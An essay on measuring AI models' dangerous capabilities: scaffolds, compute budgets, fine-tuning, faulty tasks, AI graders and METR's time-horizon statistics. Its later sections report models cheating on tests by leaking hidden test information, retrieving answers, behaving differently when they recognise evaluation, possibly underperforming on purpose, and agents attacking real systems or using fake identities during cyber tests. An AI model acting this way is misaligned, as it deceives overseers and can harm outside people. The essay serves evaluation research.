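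Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder questions, when he excluded the faulty attempts, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds of the three Anthropic models, while GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. A 6-point gap could be due to chance, since the best of three scores will exceed the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good. Adding structure can also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% on the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its best result.

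More elaborate scaffolds were not always more expensive. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the scaffold that planned first averaged about 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro with that scaffold had the highest accuracy (86%) and the lowest cost ($0.23 per correct answer). The most expensive combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the planner, actor and rater, cost $1.20 per correct answer.

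*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) tested three models with all four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. But each combination was tried only once on each of 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results are a reason to test several scaffolds, but they are too noisy to show how much the choice matters.

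METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little difference between its own scaffolds and commercial ones. METR compared them by the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with OpenAI's Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was significant. METR notes that companies build the commercial scaffolds mainly for work alongside a person. GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

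METR's earlier, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR was therefore comparing the commercial scaffolds with its own scaffolds that already suited each model, which may explain why it found smaller effects than Starace. Changing the scaffold may matter most when the existing one lacks something the model needs, and may add little otherwise.

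A scaffold can also raise the score by doing some of the model's work. Zhang and colleagues examined a data-collection benchmark whose standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the result. With this scaffold, all seven models submitted identical, correct data on one task. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and two scored zero. A dangerous-capability evaluation should include the scaffold's help in the score if the relevant attackers could obtain or build a similar scaffold.

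### More attempts or longer ones

Extra attempts are most useful when the user can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, but may not know which of ten laboratory plans is sound. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied both cases with gpt-oss, which OpenAI later released for anyone to download. On multiple-choice biology tests, running the model many times and taking its most common answer did not improve the score. On professional-level hacking challenges, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

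An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. The earlier hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is enough for 25 short attempts. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 72% chance that at least one succeeds, so short attempts are the better use of tokens. That advantage disappears if the model fails the same tasks on every attempt.

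Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the hardest tasks require long attempts. AISI and the security company Irregular found that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget rules out success on the longest tasks first.

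In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best recent models' time horizon, the length of cyber tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in AISI's collection, which takes 12 hours.

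Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who measured the effect of budget on last year's model and applied the same correction to this year's would probably underestimate the new model's capabilities.

These gains do not extend to every kind of task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Written biology tests may therefore depend less on the budget, although HealthBench is only indirect evidence about them. On software tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens.

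The AI Security Institute and Irregular also calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway. A cost-conscious attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. A well-funded attacker might choose a larger one, because the success rate can keep rising even as each success gets more expensive.

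### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could achieve this way. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

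The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's scores on general tests. To maximise its biological abilities, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist problems, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with access to a terminal and a browser.

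The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On a written test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. In external tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

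The cyber training had little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. Having it imitate successful attempts by another model, or choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try to restore biological information that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not give the competing open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, and some margins of error were several percentage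 points wide.

In the failed cyber attempts, the model often misjudged time limits, mishandled tools or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to weak general ability as an agent, which extensive earlier training was already meant to improve. But an attacker with a better scaffold might fix some of these problems without further training. The result is better understood as a lower bound on the worst case, obtained by a strong team with a great deal of computing power.

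### When elicitation bounds what an outsider could do

An evaluator's best result can sometimes be an upper bound on what an outside user would achieve. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes tests in which a red team plays the attacker and tries to get the most harmful performance it can. If the red team is at least as capable as the attacker and works under the same conditions, the attacker should not be able to do better.

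Whether the red team is capable enough to bound what attackers could do depends on how its skills, labour and computing power compare with theirs. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and be more skilled than most of them. The same team would be a poor substitute for a state's hacking unit, so a test may give a valid bound for one kind of attacker and not for another. A red team limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt also cannot bound what an attacker with 50 million could do.

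The result also holds only while the model, its tools and the available methods stay the same. Redwood accepts that no red team can match everyone who works on openly released models, and that new scaffolds or training methods might make those models much more dangerous. It proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve. A lone attacker would mostly rely on published techniques, which the red team could also use.

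Repeating the test helps only if the developer can act on the result. A developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models could at most put an upper bound on what attackers could do with the methods available in 2025.

The bound holds only if we also assume that the test tasks represent the harmful task well enough, as Barnett and Thiergart require, and that the model does not deliberately underperform.

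### Whether evaluators can know how large the gap is

Evaluators can measure the improvement from every method they try, but the elicitation gap also includes improvements from methods they have not tried. Some evidence suggests that the gains from untried methods should eventually become small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns to test-time compute. In every release period it examines, performance levels off beyond some number of tokens. It also estimates that matching a model trained with ten times as much compute requires about 25 times as much compute at test time. If returns diminish in this way across methods, a team could keep improving its elicitation until the gains became small and treat the remaining gap as a modest error.

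The opposing argument relies on cases where a new method brought a sudden improvement, as Glazunov and Brand found with GPT-4 Turbo. With the original prompt, the model's score rose slowly over 20 attempts, and they expected it to level off at around 0.50 because every success was only a partial solution. An evaluator who had waited for the score to level off would have estimated the model's maximum at about half of what it later achieved with tools.

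The effect of a larger compute budget has also changed from one generation of models to the next. According to the AI Security Institute, the performance of many models used to level off quickly as the budget grew, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, newer models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. A plateau in an older model is therefore weak evidence that its successor will plateau at the same budget.

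An evaluator can use diminishing returns to predict how much more of the same method would raise a score, but not how much a different method would. The best available guide to the latter is how much later teams have improved on earlier scores. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of programming tasks from 33% to 62%. Such examples probably overstate the typical improvement, because researchers have less reason to publish attempts that produced none. AISI's protocol requests that its own researchers record negative results, and a public collection of such results would reduce this bias. Until one exists, a developer deciding whether to release weights has good reason to allow for a large improvement from other methods, even when its own scores have levelled off.

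### Ways to reduce the gap

Evaluators can draw a curve of score against token budget from a single set of runs. They give every attempt the largest budget they can, record how many tokens it had used when it finished, and count it as a failure at any budget below that number. METR used this method to check whether its token limits were too low. The curve may understate performance at small budgets, because a model told it has 50 million tokens may use more of them on the same task than one told it has 2 million.

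A model's performance may still be improving with compute even if its measured success rate is flat over a short stretch. If the hypothetical model's success rate rises steadily from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. With one attempt at each of 40 independent tasks, there is an 11% chance that a given doubling produces no new successes and the curve looks flat. Over two doublings, the chance falls to about 1%. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as compute increases.

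McFadyen and colleagues found that the most useful way to spend extra compute varied between benchmarks. Letting models submit repeated answers helped broadly, but the value of larger token budgets, outside feedback and parallel attempts depended on the benchmark. A model's score can therefore level off as one method gets more compute, even though another method would still raise it.

Independent teams can find methods that the first team missed, as Project Zero did on Meta's tests. These teams are most useful when they start without the first team's prompts and scaffold, because teams that share a weak scaffold may agree on a score that is too low.

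Reading failed attempts can reveal problems that have little to do with the model's ability. METR examined tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. In other runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of a limited supply of queries with a script that never printed the results. An evaluator can fix such problems and try again, but repeated changes based on the test tasks can tailor a scaffold to them and inflate the score. AISI's protocol therefore warns against data leakage, and Wallace and colleagues kept the professional hacking challenges out of training.

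A report should also describe how much effort went into elicitation, including staff time. The AI Security Institute recommends publishing limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. Readers who do not know about such differences may mistake the effect of extra tuning for a difference between models.

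## Faulty tasks, scoring rules and the model's conduct under test

If the answer key to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point on every attempt. More attempts make the score more precise, but they don't correct the error, and neither does better elicitation. Scoring rules and the model's behavior during testing can cause similar errors. Evaluators can find these errors by inspecting tasks and transcripts, or by rerunning the test with one condition changed.

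### Broken and leaked tasks

The best measurements of how often tasks are faulty come from general programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, all of which people reviewed before OpenAI published the set. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them, according to the technology blog Useful Machines. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble solving. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16% of the set.

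Some of the faulty tests rejected working solutions, which makes scores too low and hides differences between strong models. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This might look like slowing progress even if models were just running out of sound tasks to solve.

Leaked tasks bias scores upwards. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions had entered models' training data. Leaks can also offset the downward bias from faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct one.

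OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI considers such flaws relevant to safety because it uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework.

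Neither figure is an error rate for dangerous-capability evaluations, which outsiders can seldom audit because evaluators keep the tasks private to avoid leaks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its private training tasks for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged over 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks and loopholes. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, so human review does not guarantee that a task is sound.

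An evaluator can find a broken task by having someone complete it by the intended route, then checking that the scoring code accepts several different correct solutions. Auditing only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, finds tests that are too strict but misses those that accept wrong answers, so the evaluator should also check a sample of successes. To check whether tasks leaked into the model's training data, evaluators usually write new tasks of similar difficulty after that data was collected. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests that the model remembered some of the old ones.

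### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on testing a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than its specific capabilities, but much of the advice applies to both kinds of test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the evaluator arranges the answer options.

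Multiple-choice questions usually overstate what a model could do without the options, because it can guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to some share of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest:

*expected score = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ 4*

A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. The inflation can be larger, because a model that can eliminate implausible options may still be unable to produce the right answer without a list of options, which is what someone planning an attack would need it to do.

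Evaluators can check a multiple-choice test by asking the same questions without the options and comparing the scores. Shuffling the options shows whether the model favours certain positions, and presenting the options without the question shows whether their wording gives the answer away. Open-ended questions remove these problems, but a person or another model must judge the answers.

Even a sound test format may measure something narrower than the danger being assessed. Batalis (2026) proposes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that we read AI safety evaluations as a scientist would read an experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. For example, a high score on written questions about laboratory work supports a claim about the model's knowledge, but it would take further evidence to claim that the model could guide a novice through the work.

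### Whether cheating counts as failure

A model may also get the right result in a way the evaluator did not intend. METR (2026) saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

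METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

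Switching from the first rule to the last raises the estimate more than twentyfold, while the upper end of the interval under the first rule is eight times the lower end. The usual interval therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty in this result, which is the choice of rule.

Each rule depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cases of cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, which is right only if the model would have failed all four times without cheating. Counting it as success gives 80%, which is right only if the model would have succeeded all four times. Discarding the four attempts gives 67%, on the assumption that the model would have succeeded at the same rate in them as in the honest ones, which is doubtful if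 models cheat mainly when they are stuck.

Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. This is why the interval for the discard rule is so wide.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the attempts. The company Cursor did this after examining how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix from the project's version history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

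If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have fallen to about 32%. The repeat suggests that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. This is a rough estimate because restricting internet access may also have removed legitimate help such as documentation. The 73.0% score is slightly higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI considered sound, so either the model could pass some of the broken tasks or OpenAI somewhat overestimated how many tasks were broken.

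All of these rules depend on detecting the cheating, because undetected cases count as successes and bias the score upwards even under the strictest rule. The effect is sometimes tiny. Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a general knowledge exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases. Cheating matters much more when it is concentrated in a few difficult tasks that determine the result, as it was for METR.

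METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. In a cyber evaluation, finding a flaw in the test environment is itself a hacking skill. An evaluator can report such cases separately, as evidence about that skill, without counting them as solutions to the assigned task.

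### Checking AI graders against experts

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade long answers, such as a laboratory plan. Anthropic recommends comparing these graders with human experts, Ryan reports. An overall rate of agreement is not enough, because the bias depends on which mistakes the grader makes and how often the tested model is right:

*observed score = true score × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − true score) × share of wrong answers accepted*

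Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so that it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. If the model's true score is 60%, the measured score will be 58%. If the true score is 10%, the measured score will be 18%, nearly twice as high. Models rarely succeed on many dangerous tasks, so a few wrongly accepted answers can account for much of the score.

An evaluator who knows the two acceptance rates can solve the formula for the true score, but in practice the rates are estimates. If experts identify 50 wrong answers and the grader accepted 5 of them, the 95% interval for its rate of accepting wrong answers runs from about 3% to 22%. An observed score of 18% is then consistent with a true score anywhere from zero to about 17%, before allowing for sampling error in the observed score or uncertainty about the other rate.

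The experts should grade answers without seeing the AI grader's verdict, and at least two of them should grade the same answers so that the evaluator can see how often they disagree. The sample should include answers from the newest model, because a grader that catches an older model's short, obvious errors may miss subtler errors in fluent plans.

### Refusals that hide capability

A refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The difference of almost 38 points reflects the model's safeguards and is not evidence of weaker scientific knowledge.

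The appropriate figure depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. The lower figure describes what an ordinary user would get from the released product. It greatly underestimates what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards, as did gpt-oss's initial score of zero on a written biology test.

Safeguards can also replace the model under test. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, they sent some of Fable 5's tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the combined system passed 22.0%. The first figure leaves out the tasks that triggered the safeguards and the second includes another model's work, so neither is Fable 5's score on the full benchmark.

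Evaluators can reveal the problem by recording refusals and diversions separately from failures. To measure the hidden capability, they need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If the weights are not public, outsiders can get one only from the developer. AISI tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are filters, separate from the model, that block dangerous requests and outputs, so with them off the model may still refuse because of its training. Transcripts can show whether it does, and further training can reduce these refusals.

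### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic tries to measure it in audits of its models' behaviour. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice.

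*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. These rates exclude cases in which a model recognised the test but made the same choices anyway, so recognition itself may be more common. Anthropic also thinks its methods may miss some cases, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

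cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap. If awareness influenced choices in 43% of transcripts, the overall rate of misbehaviour could have changed by anything from nothing to 43 percentage points, depending on what the model would otherwise have done.

It is also hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would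 misbehave. On a capability test, a model that recognises it is being tested could also deliberately underperform, on someone's instructions or by its own choice, which would make its score too low.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is a poor check. In one of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief explained less of its behaviour than Anthropic first thought.

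Editing the evidence and rerunning the model is a better check because it measures how the belief changes the model's behaviour. Another method is to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that misbehaviour increased when Anthropic did this. If so, the ordinary test understated the problem, although suppressing the signals may also have side effects.

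Developers can also compare tests with real use. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, a separate model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI also warns that a newer model may easily recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one, so the comparison has to be repeated for each generation.

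METR argues that a clean result gives less assurance when a model is aware that it is being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misconduct well would both pass the test.

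METR thinks that ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot resolve this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Such access would let evaluators examine training and internal use as well as test results, though they might still miss well-hidden misconduct.

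### Safer test environments and realism

Evaluators used to give models open internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge with this access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the attempts. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had enabled access so that agents could download the tools they needed, and had not expected them to use it this way.

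Faulty tasks contributed to the problem. In some attempts, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, although some agents broke the limits even with the instructions they needed. Checking that each task is solvable therefore makes the test safer as well as more accurate.

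AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring attempts as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access, which they used to grant by default.

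Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents. It asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and confirm that each challenge has a solution. It also asks that prompts state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." Prompts in those incidents had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

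These restrictions can bias a capability score in either direction. Without the internet, a model cannot download specialist tools or read about a new software flaw, so its score may understate what an attacker could achieve. It also cannot look up the answer to the test, which would inflate its score. Both effects may have contributed to the 14-point drop when Cursor restricted access, but the two scores alone are not enough to separate them.

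Monitoring also complicates scoring. If a model tries to escape the test environment, Anthropic's monitor blocks the attempt and ends the task. The evaluator must then either count the run as a failure or discard it, which raises the same difficulties as scoring a run in which the model cheated. If more capable models trigger the monitor more often, counting every stopped run as a failure could make a stronger model look weaker.

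A simulated internet might preserve some of the realism. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic version of the web for testing agents that use a browser. When an agent visits what appears to be a real address, a local program supplies an artificial page. Google avoided unusual addresses because they made agents suspect a test. For cyber evaluations, a similar system could provide copies of common tools and documentation while blocking access to real targets. But a convincing copy is difficult to build, and small inconsistencies could increase evaluation awareness.

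An evaluator can estimate the effect of the restrictions by running the same low-risk tasks with and without supervised internet access, after blocking access to any published solutions. This comparison is least practical for the most dangerous tasks, where the effect matters most. Reports should at least state what access the model had and how many attempts the monitor stopped. Otherwise, readers comparing scores from before and after the 2026 changes could mistake the effect of a stricter test environment for a drop in capability.

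## Statistical model and human reference times: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon shows how much a statistical model and its inputs can affect a capability estimate, because METR and outside analysts have varied both on the same data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% horizon to express what AI systems can do in terms of human ability. It is the time humans take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

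METR's time horizon measures general capability rather than dangerous capabilities specifically, because its tasks are mostly ordinary work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. But METR prioritizes models whose results help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and the AI Security Institute measures cyber capability in a similar way.

### How METR calculates the horizon

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 similar tasks. A model usually makes six or eight attempts at each task, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the time t that a person needs for the task:

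*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, a model would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Changing only the slope, to 1, would make these figures 92% and 29%.

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one, which gives:

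*80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)*

A slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours give an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. These values roughly match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The two horizons are not independent because the curve has only two parameters. In a note for METR, one of the original study's main authors points out that improving on tasks a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

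METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR computes a confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers sampling error from the limited number of tasks and attempts, but METR calculates it as if the logistic curve were correct and the human times exact.

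A 50% chance of success at a given task length is also an average over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

### The choice of tasks

In March 2026, METR compared the main sources of uncertainty in its estimates and concluded that the choice of tasks matters most. About 230 tasks have to cover a range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. They differ in subject and in how clearly they define success, so the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length. The bootstrap interval often runs from about half to twice the estimate, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

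A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. The prompts and solutions of 34 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, even unintentionally. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from excluding the five RE-Bench research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, where the previous model, Opus 4.5, never did. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%.

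Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems outside the suite. METR therefore suspects that the horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 on private tasks because a few tasks strongly influence the estimate, not because the public tasks leaked. It still considers using only private tasks reasonable, and an evaluator mainly worried about leaks would have reported 7 hours instead of 12.

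### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitting method penalises these unexpected failures heavily. The penalty is logarithmic, so a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance is penalised ten times as much as one that it gave a 50% chance. A flatter curve avoids the penalty, but it lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon of strong models.

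METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR then tried about ten other methods. One gives all AI models the same slope, and another caps the chance of success at 99.5% however short the task. Some use curves that approach certainty more slowly, and others fit the data without assuming a particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them gave recent models shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than METR's standard method did.

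METR compared the methods' predictive accuracy by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The common slope predicted best, but several other methods, including the standard one, did about as well. Based on METR's published figures, the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours. The standard method's estimate of 12 hours is at the high end of several estimates that the data support about equally well.

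In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted one flexible curve relating task difficulty to human time, using METR's results for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the common-slope logistic curve. A developer would be unwise to set a capability threshold at, say, 15 minutes, because a slight improvement in a model could move its horizon far past the threshold.

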